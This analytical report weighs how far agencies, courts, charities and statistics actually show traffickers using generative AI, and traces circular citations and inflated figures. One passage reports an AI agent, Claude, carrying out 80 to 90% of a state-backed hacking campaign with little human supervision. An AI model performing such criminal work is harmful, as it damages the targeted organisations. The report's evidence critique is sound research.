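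OHCHR and IOM draw on testimony about recruitment, some of it second-hand. This testimony is strong evidence of trafficking, but it doesn't establish whether recruiters used AI. A chatbot can write an ordinary-looking advert, but recruiters were writing such adverts before chatbots existed. Citing OHCHR or IOM for the claim that traffickers use AI to recruit victims would require testimony from a survivor who knew how the advert was written.

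### Which bodies rely on one another

A claim that UNODC, INTERPOL, IOM and the OSCE all make sounds as if four organisations had reached it separately. On trafficking into scam centres, they share a good deal of information:

- The OSCE and Bali Process brief cites UNODC on the growth of trafficking for forced criminality. IOM hosts the Bali Process office in Bangkok and helps to run it.
- IOM's warning of July 2026, which the South African site IT-Online reported, uses new UNODC data to show the scale of the problem.
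- The UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute cites INTERPOL three times in the opening notes of its trend bulletin, UNICRI's *Crime Justice Trends Quartely* (2026). For a February 2026 report on abuse in scam centres, it cites a UN News story instead of the report itself.

It is reasonable for these bodies to reuse each other's figures. IOM would waste money by redoing UNODC's estimates, and most of the borrowing concerns the size of the scam industry, not AI. But when the bodies agree on, say, the number of people in compounds, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Joint statements need particular care, because a claim signed by both UNODC and the EU has not been checked twice.

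There is no visible sign that either INTERPOL or UNODC copied the other's statements on AI in recruitment, but neither has published enough to show that they are independent. The UNODC Global Report came out four months after OpenAI's post on Poipet, so UNODC's researchers may have had that case in mind. If so, UNODC and OpenAI should count as one source.

Borrowed claims are easier to trace in work further from the agencies. *Synthetic Proximity*, a paper by Levesque on the University of Hull's website, lists what AI allows traffickers to do, such as deceiving people remotely and at scale, and cites the OSCE and Bali Process brief and Levesque's own earlier work. The paper then describes this as "already evident" in scam centres and gives AI-generated advertisements as an example. Levesque may have other grounds for that sentence, but the brief does not support it, because its section on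 adverts describes what criminals can or may do. The C4ADS study of scam software also borrowed from the brief, so Levesque, C4ADS and the brief count as one source for the recruitment claim.

### What agencies may know but not publish

The agencies have a reasonable defence for withholding evidence. INTERPOL works with information from national police forces and UNODC with court files from governments, and some of this material could identify a victim or warn a suspect. Their staff have seen far more than they can publish. They may also see conduct that survivors and AI companies miss. UNODC found that specialised trafficking networks increasingly supply workers to scam compounds and take a fee for each person. A recruiter in such a network might use a chatbot to write adverts hundreds of kilometres from the compound, where no captive worker would see him do it, and the police force that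 arrests him might be the only one to find out.

Agencies also have to warn people before the evidence is complete. The OSCE and the Bali Process Regional Support Office wrote their paper as a starting point for discussion and recommended that researchers start monitoring traffickers' use of AI. In July 2026, ICAT, the UN-led coordination group, asked technology platforms to help detect deceptive recruitment and preserve digital evidence. These recommendations and requests are sensible whether or not traffickers have used AI to write adverts, and following them could produce the documented cases that are now missing.

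But secrecy is a better explanation for the missing names than for the missing numbers. INTERPOL's update breaks down the facilitators of trafficking into scam centres by age and sex without identifying any of them. UNODC's press release gives a range of $500 to $7,000 per victim for recruiters' fees and attributes it to "a limited number of investigations", so readers know how little evidence the range rests on. Reports could give similar detail about AI without naming anyone, such as how many of the 1,200 court narratives mention a chatbot or a fabricated image, and whether the court had the chat history or only a witness's word.

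## What national agencies, courts and charities have recorded

UNODC gets its court cases from national governments, so national records should contain more detail about traffickers' use of AI than the global report does. Official reports in the United States and Britain say that criminals are using AI to exploit people. But neither the American passages quoted in newspapers nor the British chapter on AI describes a trafficker who did so.

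### The US State Department's reports

The State Department reports to Congress every year on how well governments are fighting trafficking. Its 2025 report covers April 2024 to March 2025, according to Freedom Collaborative's *The delayed U.S. TIP Report names Cambodia as a state sponsor* (2025). Telegraph India (2025) quoted several of the report's sentences on AI, and WPLG's *Trump administration’s human trafficking report warns about criminals’ AI uses* (2025) quoted others. The table groups these sentences by claim.

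| Claim | Wording | Who does it | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing messages in victims' own languages | "are increasingly weaponising AI" | "Criminals" | Conduct, and a rise |
| Exploiting people with fake images, video and voices | "are used", "including for human trafficking" | Nobody named | Conduct |
| Some 20,000 AI-made child abuse images on one dark web forum | A count | Nobody named | Conduct, but not trafficking |
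| Running schemes across several countries | "can execute" | "Traffickers" | Possibility |
| Posing as children, friends or relatives | "may also use" | "Traffickers" | Possibility |
| Making victims use AI images on other people | "may", in Telegraph India's paraphrase | Traffickers, by implication | Possibility |
| Abuse images leading to child sex trafficking | "can serve as a gateway" | "Predators" | Possibility |

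In these sentences, the Department describes only what traffickers "can" or "may" do. Its unqualified statement about translation is about "criminals", and the "victims" who receive the messages could be people losing their savings to a romance scam. Trafficked workers have described using AI in such scams. The Department may also have been repeating the OSCE and the Bali Process Regional Support Office, whose brief on translation and recruitment came out in November 2024, during the period the report covers.

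The sentence about fake images is the only unqualified statement that mentions trafficking. It groups trafficking with sextortion and the production of child abuse material, so it would be true even if nearly all the fakes were used in those other crimes. The U.S. Department of State's instructions to embassies, the *2026 Trafficking in Persons Report Assessment Questions*, are stricter. Under them, some crimes count as trafficking only if the offender committed them in order to exploit someone for commercial sex, labour or services. The images on the dark web forum would not meet that condition without evidence of what the offenders did to a child.

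One of the claims hedged with "may" has better evidence than those stated as fact. Workers from scam compounds have since described using AI on strangers while captive, although most described using it for text rather than images.

Some of the coverage was less careful than the report. WPLG opened its story with "human traffickers' increased use of artificial intelligence", but Telegraph India quoted a sentence about increasing use that refers to criminals in general.

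The instructions also give some idea of where such sentences come from. Embassies should seek information from all available sources, including ministries, police, charities, research and the media, and should cite what they used. The Department may therefore have a source on file for each sentence about AI, but a newspaper article would be enough. Before giving a government credit, the Department must receive case details showing that the crimes involved were trafficking. A general remark about AI gives no government credit, so it does not require those details.

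The next edition came out on 8 October 2026, as the U.S. Department of State's *Release of the 2026 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2026) announced. Press accounts of two of its country chapters contain no claim about traffickers using AI, but they don't show what the Department wrote about AI elsewhere. The only AI mentioned in The Tribune's *US Trafficking Report acknowledges India’s efforts* (2026) is a government tool, launched in January 2026 to map places where trafficking and child marriage are common. Infobae's *EE.UU. destacó esfuerzos de El Salvador contra la trata de personas* (2026) lists social media, messaging platforms, online loans and money transfers as tools for recruiting people with false offers of work or study.

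The El Salvador account shows that the Department can report figures when a government has collected them. The authorities investigated 58 suspected cases in 2025, of which 37 concerned sexual exploitation, 10 concerned labour and 11 were unspecified. The account gives no figure for the "growing use" of online tools.

### The British claim that AI works "at scale"

Eleanor Lyons, the UK's Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner, went further than the State Department in May 2026. In her foreword to her office's *Anticipating Exploitation*, she wrote that AI and digital platforms "are transforming how traffickers identify, recruit, and control victims at scale". The radio station LBC used the second half of the sentence in the headline of Clarke's story, *AI making it easier for human traffickers*. The British charity CARE also quoted the sentence in *Modern Slavery* (2026).

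The report is a futures exercise, meant to prepare for developments up to 2036 and not to measure what is happening now. A consultancy, Decision Analysis Services, carried it out, starting with a search of research, official reports and the media, partly with an AI tool. It then sent a questionnaire in two rounds to people in government, policing, charities, universities and survivor groups. In the first round, respondents named threats and judged the impact, likelihood and urgency of each. In the second, they saw everyone's pooled answers and could revise their own. The consultants consolidated the results into 21 threats, which workshop participants turned into five future scenarios. Representatives of 13 survivor panels reviewed the work at the end.

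"AI-enabled Recruitment of Victims" was one of five threats with a "very high" impact rating. The rating is a good measure of what experienced people worry about, but it reflects how much harm they expect, not how many cases they have seen. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than if they had answered independently, because they revised their answers after seeing each other's. The Commissioner warns that the threats reflect respondents' judgements and "do not necessarily represent established fact".

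The foreword omits that warning and is more definite than the chapter on AI. The chapter opens with what AI "is expected to" do and how offenders "may increasingly exploit" it. Where the chapter refers to AI "expanding the pool of potential victims", the foreword uses nearly the same words but drops "potential".

The chapter does contain some statements about the present, but their footnotes lead mostly to fraud:

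- It names the OSCE and UNODC as having identified generative AI as a significant enabler of trafficking, fraud and forced scamming. The footnote cites only *New Frontiers*, the brief that acknowledged "very little research" on the subject.
- It states that AI tools have produced realistic job adverts, and cites a survey of scam losses by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance.
- It states that "frontline agencies report cases" of AI-generated documents and messages "used in exploitation". The footnotes give the same scam survey again and a UNODC report on cyber-enabled fraud and underground banking. Judging by their titles, neither is a record of what anti-trafficking workers have seen.
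- It states that police and academic reports note a growing use of AI-generated profiles to recruit and control victims. This would be the most useful evidence of all, but it has no footnote.

Three links elsewhere in the report contain the tag ChatGPT adds to web addresses it supplies, so someone probably used the chatbot to find sources. Those sources may be good, but the tags are another reason to check a footnote's source before relying on it.

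The Commissioner also cites 23,411 referrals of potential victims in 2025 to the National Referral Mechanism, the British system for identifying them. That was 22% more than the year before and the highest total on record. Lyons attributes the rise to growth in the crime, not just better detection. The total covers every form of exploitation, and she does not say how many referrals involved AI.

The National Crime Agency, several police units and dozens of charities contributed to the project, so some participants may well have handled a case in which a trafficker used AI. The report's chapter on the subject describes no such case and quotes no survivor. The claim that AI is already transforming recruitment "at scale" is therefore an institution's statement, and the forecasts for 2036 are not evidence of current use. The LBC story and CARE's page both repeat the Commissioner, so they are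 not additional evidence.

### Prosecutions

A court judgment could be much better evidence than either report, because a prosecutor has to prove what the defendant did. One web search and one news search, both in English, found no trafficking charge, judgment or agreed statement of facts in which a defendant used generative AI to traffic someone. Such a case may still exist, because neither search covered a court database and many trafficking trials never reach the English-language press.

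The closest match is from Mexico City, where eight students at the National Polytechnic Institute accused a fellow student, Diego N, of altering their photographs with AI for sexual exploitation. According to Día a Día, he had been in custody since October 2023. In March 2024, La Silla Rota's *Caso Diego "N"* (2024) reported a further charge of trafficking in persons, for allegedly storing photographs of minors performing sexual acts.

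In December 2024, El Venezolano (2024) reported that a judge had acquitted Diego N. in the AI case of offences against the sexual privacy of two of the women. Investigators had found 166,900 photos and 2,012 videos on his iPad, but according to the women's lawyer, the judge did not consider this sufficient proof. El Cronista reported that Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, responded by calling for sexual violence committed with AI to be made a crime. A judge later sentenced him to five years in prison for trafficking "in their form of child pornography", according to Ground News' *Sentenced to Five Years in Prison Diego N*.

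Headlines mention AI alongside this man's trafficking conviction, but the two belong to different accusations against him. The trafficking charge concerned images of minors that he had stored, and none of these reports states that AI produced them. Storing images is not trafficking under the UN protocol, because it does not involve recruiting, moving or holding anyone. Mexican prosecutors could charge it as trafficking because national law classifies the offence that way.

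Unclear legal labels also complicate research in El Salvador. Infobae reports that the country was still pursuing older trafficking cases against 515 people in 2025. Of these, 494 were alleged leaders of the MS-13 gang, whom prosecutors accused of unspecified forms of trafficking. A researcher studying gangs' use of AI there would first have to establish what kind of trafficking was alleged.

Three recent American cases show what prosecutors do record about technology.

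| Case | Charges | Technology described | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Richardson, Manhattan | Two counts of sex trafficking, and others | Text messages, escort websites, Zelle payments | None reported |
| Zengzeng Liu, federal court in Boston, July 2026 | Prostitution and travel offences | WeChat, sex advertisements, altered documents | None reported |
| Brett Dadig, Pittsburgh | Cyberstalking, and others | ChatGPT, a podcast | Yes, but no trafficking |

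Our Town Downtown's *Sex Trafficking Indictment Shows New Tech in Oldest Profession* describes the Manhattan case. Richardson allegedly offered to help an 18-year-old woman find work as a dancer, told her she owed him $10,000 for this, and threatened her. Between May and August 2024 she went on dozens of prostitution "dates" and gave him most of the money. He also posted advertisements for her on escort websites. The "new tech" in the headline is texting, websites and a payment app.

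The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) describes Liu's alleged business in Boston as an international sex trafficking operation that recruited women from Japan, Vietnam, China and the Philippines. But Boston 25 News' *Women recruited from overseas, forced into sex brothels* reports that the charges are persuading someone to travel for prostitution and using interstate facilities to promote unlawful activity. A search restricted to trafficking charges would miss the case, although some of the women told investigators that they were not allowed to leave. This is the opposite of the problem with the label in Mexico. Liu also allegedly used altered documents to rent the apartments. An image generator or ordinary editing software could have produced them, and the charges do not depend on which was used.

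Dadig's indictment describes his use of a chatbot, though his case is unrelated to trafficking. He allegedly harassed 11 women across more than five states and used ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend" (404 Media, *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says*). The charges include cyberstalking (Landymore, *ChatGPT Encouraged a Violent Stalker, Court Documents Allege*). American prosecutors evidently describe a defendant's chatbot use when they know about it and it helps to explain the crime.

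But the lack of a known prosecution is only weak evidence that traffickers are not using AI. As with UNODC's court narratives, slow trials and strong testimony from victims could keep a trafficker's use of a chatbot out of the record. The lack of a known prosecution is a better reason to doubt claims that such use is already well documented.

### Sex advertisements and fake intimate images

Writing sex advertisements is an obvious use for a chatbot, since a trafficker may need many of them in a language he writes badly. *Behind the Profile*, a study of adult services websites that the UK Commissioner published in February 2026, drew on data from 12 platforms and interviews with 12 victims. According to the summary in *Anticipating Exploitation*, some of the women were fully controlled by pimps or gangs, who managed their online profiles and kept their earnings. Others felt in control at first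 but lost control over time.

The summary does not mention AI, but it suggests why interviews might not reveal its use. If someone else manages a woman's profile, she may never see how he writes it. The study also found at least three signs of exploitation or trafficking in 59% of the advertisements. This figure is not an estimate of how many of the women were trafficked, because such signs cannot confirm any single case. It also does not show how many of the advertisements AI wrote.

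If a man invents a debt, as Richardson allegedly did, and uses a chatbot to advertise the woman who "owes" it, he is using generative AI in the exploitation stage of trafficking. American federal law lists advertising a person among the acts that can make up sex trafficking. A woman who works for herself and has a chatbot write her profile is not a trafficking victim, but her advertisement might be identical. An investigator therefore has to find out who controls the woman's phone, movements and money.

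Fake intimate images can play a more direct part in trafficking, because a threat to publish one can itself be the coercion that the definition requires. In an invented example, a man uses AI to make a fake nude picture of a woman from her holiday photos. Demanding $500 to keep it private would be blackmail, but threatening to send it to her parents unless she moves into his flat and sells sex would be trafficking, because he would be recruiting and harbouring her by threat in order to exploit her. If he made the picture only months later, when she tried to leave, AI would have helped him keep her but not recruit her.

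It is easier to prove that an image is fake than that an advertisement was written by a machine. The victim knows that she never posed for the picture, and the trafficker's threat may still be on her phone. Shelters and hotlines are well placed to document threats made with fake images, if victims are not too ashamed to mention them. An investigator would still need to check that the trafficker used a generative model and not ordinary photo-editing software.

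Official statements about children often blur these distinctions. The Colorado Department of Public Safety's *Online Recruitment of Child Sex Trafficking Becoming Endemic* lists AI among the tools traffickers use to "identify and manipulate victims", and describes its use as increasing. It cites a rise in reports of online enticement and child sexual exploitation to an American clearing house, but those reports cover many offenders who never trafficked anyone.

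The UK Commissioner's chapter on online sexual exploitation also relies partly on figures on child abuse. It cites the National Crime Agency, which reported that police now arrest about 1,000 child sexual abuse suspects a month. The agency blames technology for the rise in abuse, but none of the examples given requires generative AI. They are online forums that normalise abuse material, mainstream platforms where offenders find and groom children, and encrypted or dark web services.

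### Forced labour, domestic servitude and county lines

There is even less evidence of AI use in forced labour outside scam compounds. The most specific British claim concerns the care sector, which relies heavily on migrant workers. According to the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner, cases of data being manipulated, sometimes to forge documents and automate messages, "demonstrate the potential" for AI to help hide labour exploitation there. She gives no source for these cases, and her claim is about what AI could do. A forged payslip would not show that AI was used, since an employer can make one without it.

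The same chapter describes two other problems that readers could mistake for traffickers using generative AI. One is the treatment of people who label data for AI companies, many of them in Kenya. Some observers have called it "modern-day slavery", but the allegations are about how employers treat workers who help build AI, not about traffickers using it. The other is the software that delivery platforms use to assign jobs, monitor riders and set their pay. It may leave workers more vulnerable, but it does not need to generate text or images, and most riders are not trafficking victims.

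The existing casework describes older methods. In 2024, the Royal College of Nursing, a British union, released data on 134 cases of care workers reporting exploitation by their employers, up from 22 in 2021. Employers demanded large sums for visa costs from workers who wanted to leave and threatened workers with deportation, and some kept workers' passports. Unseen, the charity that runs the UK's modern slavery helpline, reported 492 potential victims in the construction industry in 2024. Recruiters for construction and manufacturing often work through social media, and exploiters often provide the housing, which ties workers to them.

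These figures cover complaints and potential victims, not proven trafficking, and the Commissioner does not report how many involved AI. They do show that an employer can control a worker with only a visa, a debt and a withheld passport. A chatbot might help such an employer write a contract or a threatening letter, but most of the employer's power over the worker comes from the immigration rules.

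The Commissioner's chapter on AI also omits two other forms of exploitation, domestic servitude, in which someone is forced to work in a private home, and "county lines", the British name for gangs that use children to carry and sell drugs in other towns. The experts who answered the questionnaire rated county lines a high-impact threat, but listed it separately from technology. In both crimes, personal contact often matters more than written text. A gang may recruit a boy through an older friend, and a family may find a maid through a relative. It is easier to imagine AI being used to recruit a domestic worker from abroad, whose job advert and contract could leave the same traces as any other migrant's.

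### What charities add

Charities hear from victims directly, but some of their statements about AI repeat other sources, so they aren't independent evidence. CARE relies on Lyons's foreword. *25 Years of Progress*, from the American charity LifeWay Network, reviews the State Department's report and repeats its warning that AI brings threats as well as opportunities.

A charity's hotline can provide much better evidence than its website. The Manhattan investigation began with a lead to the National Human Trafficking Hotline in summer 2025 and resulted in an indictment with dates, a sum of money and a named defendant. If Richardson had threatened the woman with a fabricated image, the same call could have led investigators to it. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner reports that police in Britain seldom act on intelligence from the Modern Slavery Helpline, so a caller's account of a fake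 image or a chatbot might stay in the charity's records.

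## Figures often cited as evidence, and what they count

None of the five figures below is a count of traffickers using generative AI. Warnings about traffickers and AI often include a number, which makes it look as though somebody has measured the problem. To judge such a figure, a reader has to trace it to its source and check who counted, in what unit and over what period, and whether the definition included trafficking.

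| Figure | Unit | Who counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440,419 AI-related reports | Reports to a child-protection hotline | NCMEC, mostly from companies' reports | January to June 2025 |
| 600% rise in deepfake "mentions" | Keywords in Telegram groups | UNODC | February to July 2024 |
| 20,000 AI images on one forum | Images, whether or not illegal | Probably a British charity | Probably one month in 2023 |
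| Over half of African cybercrime | Police forces' survey answers | INTERPOL | Published in 2026 |
| 80–90% of tasks | Tasks in one hacking campaign | Probably Anthropic | Probably 2025 |

### NCMEC's AI-related reports

The largest of these figures comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. NCMEC announced in *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) that reports involving generative AI had risen from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. ITWeb repeated both numbers in its article about traffickers' use of technology.

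NCMEC did not present the rise as evidence about traffickers. Its table has a separate row for child sex trafficking, where reports rose from 5,976 to 62,891 over the same period. NCMEC attributed this increase to the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that requires online companies to report suspected child sex trafficking. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the trafficking reports include cases in which a buyer approaches a child directly and offers money for sex, with no apparent trafficker involved.

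The AI row counts reports, usually ones in which a company ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on NCMEC's form. Riana Pfefferkorn, who had interviewed AI companies and NCMEC about these reports, explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies ticked the box for different reasons. A company might have been reporting a newly generated image, a typed request for one, an attempt to upload a known abuse photograph to a chatbot, or an old photograph it had found in the data it was collecting to train a model.

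The last of these accounted for most of the total. A Bloomberg investigation published in January 2026, and reprinted as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), found that Amazon had sent the vast majority of the AI-related reports in 2025. Amazon had been scanning training data, nearly all of it from outside sources, for matches with known abuse images. It told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon's reports were therefore not evidence that anyone had used AI to abuse a child.

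Amazon's share of the half-year figure can only be estimated. Pfefferkorn cites a July 2025 New York Times story that gave a total of 485,000 reports, including 380,000 from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI. By those numbers, Amazon sent 78% of the reports. But the two companies' reports add up to 455,000, which is more than NCMEC's total of 440,419, so subtracting Amazon's reports from NCMEC's figure would give a misleading remainder.

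The Times headline said that AI-generated abuse images were "flooding the internet". According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper corrected the story a day later to say that the reports covered both AI-generated material and attempts to create it. The correction was still wrong about Amazon's reports. The press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated.

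In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) wrote that it had reported 1,098,047 possible matches for abuse material in 2025 and that human reviewers had since found 99.60% of them to be false positives. The reviewers confirmed 4,376, and Amazon retracted the rest.

### What remains after removing Amazon's reports

*The Work Never Stops* (NCMEC, 31 March 2026) divides the 1.5 million AI-related reports that NCMEC received in 2025 into categories, some of which are much better evidence of offenders' conduct than others.

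| Kind of report | Number in 2025 | Evidence that offenders used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million | None |
| Other abuse material found in training data | 12,000+ | None |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ | Good, though someone else may have made the material |
| Users uploading an image and typing a request | 30,000+ | Good evidence of attempts |
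| Users altering or manipulating abuse files "without prompts" | 145,000+ | Probable, but the category is unclear |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000+ | Good, but the uses vary |
| AI involved in some unknown way | 133,000+ | Unclear |

NCMEC adds together the three categories about users making, altering or possessing abuse material and reports more than 182,000 cases of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" it. Four-fifths of these are in the category "without prompts", which may mean that the user typed nothing or that the company left the user's words out of its report. The second reading is plausible because some companies' reports did lack such details. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has since begun to include prompts when it reports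 image generation.

The remaining 182,000 reports are still well over twice the 67,000 AI-related reports of every kind that NCMEC received in 2024, although better detection may explain part of the difference. The increase weighs against Pfefferkorn's conclusion in January that there "never was a massive increase" in AI-generated abuse material, though that conclusion was reasonable given what NCMEC and Amazon had disclosed by then.

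In May 2026, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page still gave 1.5 million reports for 2025, but by August NCMEC had replaced this with "more than 400,000". The number of reports with too little information rose from 133,000 to 200,000, while the other categories stayed the same. The earlier breakdown had probably left out the extra reports, since its categories added up to about 70,000 fewer than the total without Amazon's reports.

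Childlight, a child-safety institute hosted by the University of Edinburgh and UNSW Sydney, used the revised figure in November 2026 to calculate a rise of more than 8,400% since 2023, when NCMEC received 4,700 reports. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) included Childlight's caution that changes in detection and reporting may have contributed to the rise, and noted that not every report involves an AI-generated image. Infobae's *Las denuncias por material de abuso sexual infantil generado con IA* (2026) described the whole series as reports of AI-generated material, repeating the mistake newspapers had made with the earlier figure. NCMEC only began tracking AI in 2023, so the percentage is also measured from a year when companies were new to reporting it.

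Two of NCMEC's other figures are better evidence of harm because they don't depend on how companies filled in a form. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while companies had labelled only about 11,000. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 identified children who were victims of AI-generated abuse material in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

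These figures show that people use generative AI to abuse children sexually, but not how many of those people were traffickers, because NCMEC's breakdown of AI reports has no trafficking category. NCMEC warns, without giving a number, that offenders can use fake images to coerce a child into sexual activity. Such coercion could be part of a trafficking case.

### UNODC's 600% rise in deepfake mentions

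The 600% figure comes from UNODC's *Transnational Organized Crime and the Convergence of Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2024). UNODC analysed hundreds of Telegram marketplaces and forums that serve criminals in Southeast Asia. It found that mentions of deepfake-related content aimed at criminal groups rose by more than 600% between February and July 2024. A footnote cites internal research as the source.

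The mentions are largely advertising. UNODC attributes the growth to new vendors marketing AI tools to fraudsters. Unless UNODC removed duplicates, a vendor who posted the same advert every day for a month would add 30 mentions without selling anything. The rise of more than 600% must also have begun from fewer than 300 mentions, because the scale on UNODC's chart stops at 2,000.

Unlike NCMEC, UNODC connected its figure to trafficking. It listed several uses of AI-generated content, including "deceptive recruitment campaigns" for victims of forced criminality, and stated that the rise in mentions demonstrates them. But a count of deepfake keywords cannot distinguish recruiters from fraudsters trying to get past a bank's identity check. The claim about recruitment is therefore an institutional statement that the figure does not strengthen.

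Later versions of the figure also changed what was said to have risen. In its press release, UNODC (2024) presented the figure as evidence of a rise in "AI-driven crimes involving deepfakes". By April 2025, JURIST's *UN says Asia cybercrime syndicates expanding global reach with tech-fueled scams* (2025) was reporting a 600% surge in deepfake content tied to fraud. Anyone who read only the JURIST story would think that UNODC had counted fake videos.

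UNODC's figure is reasonable evidence that sellers saw a growing market for deepfakes among criminals. UNODC also cites Point Predictive, a company that examined more than 10 million messages in 25 Telegram fraud forums and found a similar surge, so the trend probably wasn't limited to the groups UNODC chose. But UNODC noted that criminals in the region still preferred human models for many romance and investment scams because the live face-swapping software on sale was poor, though UNODC expected it to improve soon.

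### The 20,000 images on a dark web forum

The US State Department's 2025 trafficking report mentions 20,000 AI-made child abuse images on a single dark web forum. Telegraph India reports that they were discovered in 2024.

The number very probably comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse material online and works to have it removed. In October 2023 the IWF reported that users had posted just over 20,000 AI-generated images to one such forum in a single month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them, chosen as the most likely to be illegal, and judged roughly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. If this is the origin, the images date from 2023, and calling all 20,000 child abuse material overstates what the analysts found.

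The IWF's count is good evidence that offenders were already using image generators in 2023, because trained analysts looked at the images and applied a legal test. But the IWF was not looking for traffickers, and its count doesn't show how many people were involved, because one person can generate hundreds of images in an afternoon.

More recent IWF counts are a better guide to how common such material is now. Infobae reports that IWF analysts found 6,310 AI images meeting the legal definition of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,500 in all of 2025. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) announced a 26,362% rise in realistic AI videos, to 3,440 in 2025, which implies that the IWF had found only 13 the year before. The increase is alarming, but the two totals show it much more clearly than the percentage does.

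### INTERPOL's survey of African police

INTERPOL's 2026 finding that over half of cybercrime in Africa uses AI comes from a survey of police forces. The answers may reflect long experience, but they are not a count of cases in which an investigator recovered a criminal's chat history. An officer who reads an unusually fluent scam email may assume that a chatbot wrote it.

Anyone quoting the figure should check which question the forces answered, because "AI was used in more than half of cases" and "more than half of forces have seen AI used" are very different findings, and a headline could shorten either to "over half". The survey is evidence that African police regard AI as a common part of cybercrime, but it does not measure trafficking.

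### "80–90%" of tasks

In the paper on the University of Hull's website, Levesque writes that criminals had AI do 80–90% of their operational work and seldom needed to step in. Levesque makes this claim in a passage about how traffickers recruit, and cites "Anthropic (2024)".

The figure matches one in a November 2025 Anthropic report on cyber-espionage, which did not concern trafficking. The report described a hacking campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers tried to break into the computer systems of companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. Levesque's reference list gives a different Anthropic title and the wrong year, so a reader who followed the citation would probably not find the espionage report.

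Anthropic based its estimate on direct observation of what Claude did in that campaign. The campaign shows that a capable group could have an AI agent carry out a long series of criminal tasks with little supervision. The idea that a trafficker could do the same is a projection. An AI agent can test thousands of passwords or lines of code and see immediately which attempts succeed, whereas a recruiter has to persuade a person to board a plane.

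In the same passage, Levesque writes that a joint investigation by French and Spanish police and INTERPOL in 2022 "demonstrated AI-enabled recruitment" across several languages and countries. This claim would be far more important if it were documented, but ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November that year, and the only tools he mentions are "digital platforms". The police may have found an older kind of AI, or ordinary social media accounts. He cites a report by EL PACCTO 2.0, the programme behind the claim about Mexican cartels' smuggling routes, and a 2025 threat assessment that his reference list credits to an S. Levesque. Anyone who wants to use the case would need to find out from EL PACCTO or the police what the software was.

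The paper is also inconsistent about how much evidence there is. Levesque acknowledges that documentation of confirmed cases "remains sparse", but concludes that AI already plays the role he describes "in documented trafficking cases". The evidence he presents fits the first statement better.

### The Jalisco cartel

The same method works for a claim without a number. In 2024 a report circulated that the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, one of Mexico's largest criminal organisations, was using AI to expand its human trafficking. The AI Incident Database lists the claim on its *Human trafficking victims* page, and readers can easily mistake a claim with an incident number for a confirmed case.

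Incident 725 is dated 14 March 2024 and rests on a single report. According to the entry, the cartel is "reportedly" using AI to expand its financial fraud and trafficking, and coerces people into illegal activities under the guise of legitimate jobs. The database lists the maker of the AI as unknown. The summary does not identify a victim or explain what the AI did. The cartel might have used it to write job adverts, or only for the fraud.

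INTERPOL's name makes the entry look stronger than it is. According to the summary, INTERPOL warned that cartels in Europe, Asia and Africa were increasingly adopting AI. The summary does not attribute the claim about Jalisco to INTERPOL, and a general warning would not confirm it. The next step would be to read the original report to find out who made the claim and how they knew.

EL PACCTO also names the Jalisco cartel in its claim about smuggling routes, but that claim concerns a different activity, so it does not corroborate this one. Both claims are institutional statements, and together they justify asking Mexican investigators whether any seized devices show the cartel using AI.

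The database lists only two other incidents that harmed trafficking victims, the KT and 007TG stories from AP's investigation, which are much better documented.

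## Whether AI has changed how many people are trafficked, and whom

UNODC's count of trafficking victims detected by governments is well above its pre-pandemic level. But most of the increase came before chatbots were widely available, and nobody has separated the effect of AI from the effects of other changes. More specific evidence from scam compounds suggests that AI may be changing whom recruiters look for and how many workers operators need, though it could raise or lower that number.

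### UNODC's victim figures

According to the Bulgarian news site Taralej's summary of UNODC's 2026 global report, authorities worldwide detected about 1.4 trafficking victims per 100,000 people in 2024. That was close to the 2022 rate and about 30% above the 2019 rate.

ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so any effect of generative AI should appear mainly after that year. The table therefore splits the increase at 2022. Its first column of figures is an approximation calculated from the other two.

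| Detected victims | 2019 to 2022 | 2022 to 2024 | 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All victims, per 100,000 people | +30% | Little change | +30% |
| Girls trafficked for sexual exploitation | +59% | +12% | +78% |
| Men | +43% | +13% | +62% |

Growth in detections slowed after 2022. Detections of girls in sexual exploitation rose by about 17% a year up to 2022 and by about 6% a year afterwards. For men, annual growth fell from about 13% to 6%.

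Girls' share of detected victims of sexual exploitation did rise faster after 2022. It was 23% in 2019, 28% in 2022 and 33% in 2024. But the number of girls rose by only 12% between 2022 and 2024, which implies that detections of everyone else in sexual exploitation fell by roughly a tenth. Much of the recent rise in the girls' share therefore comes from that fall.

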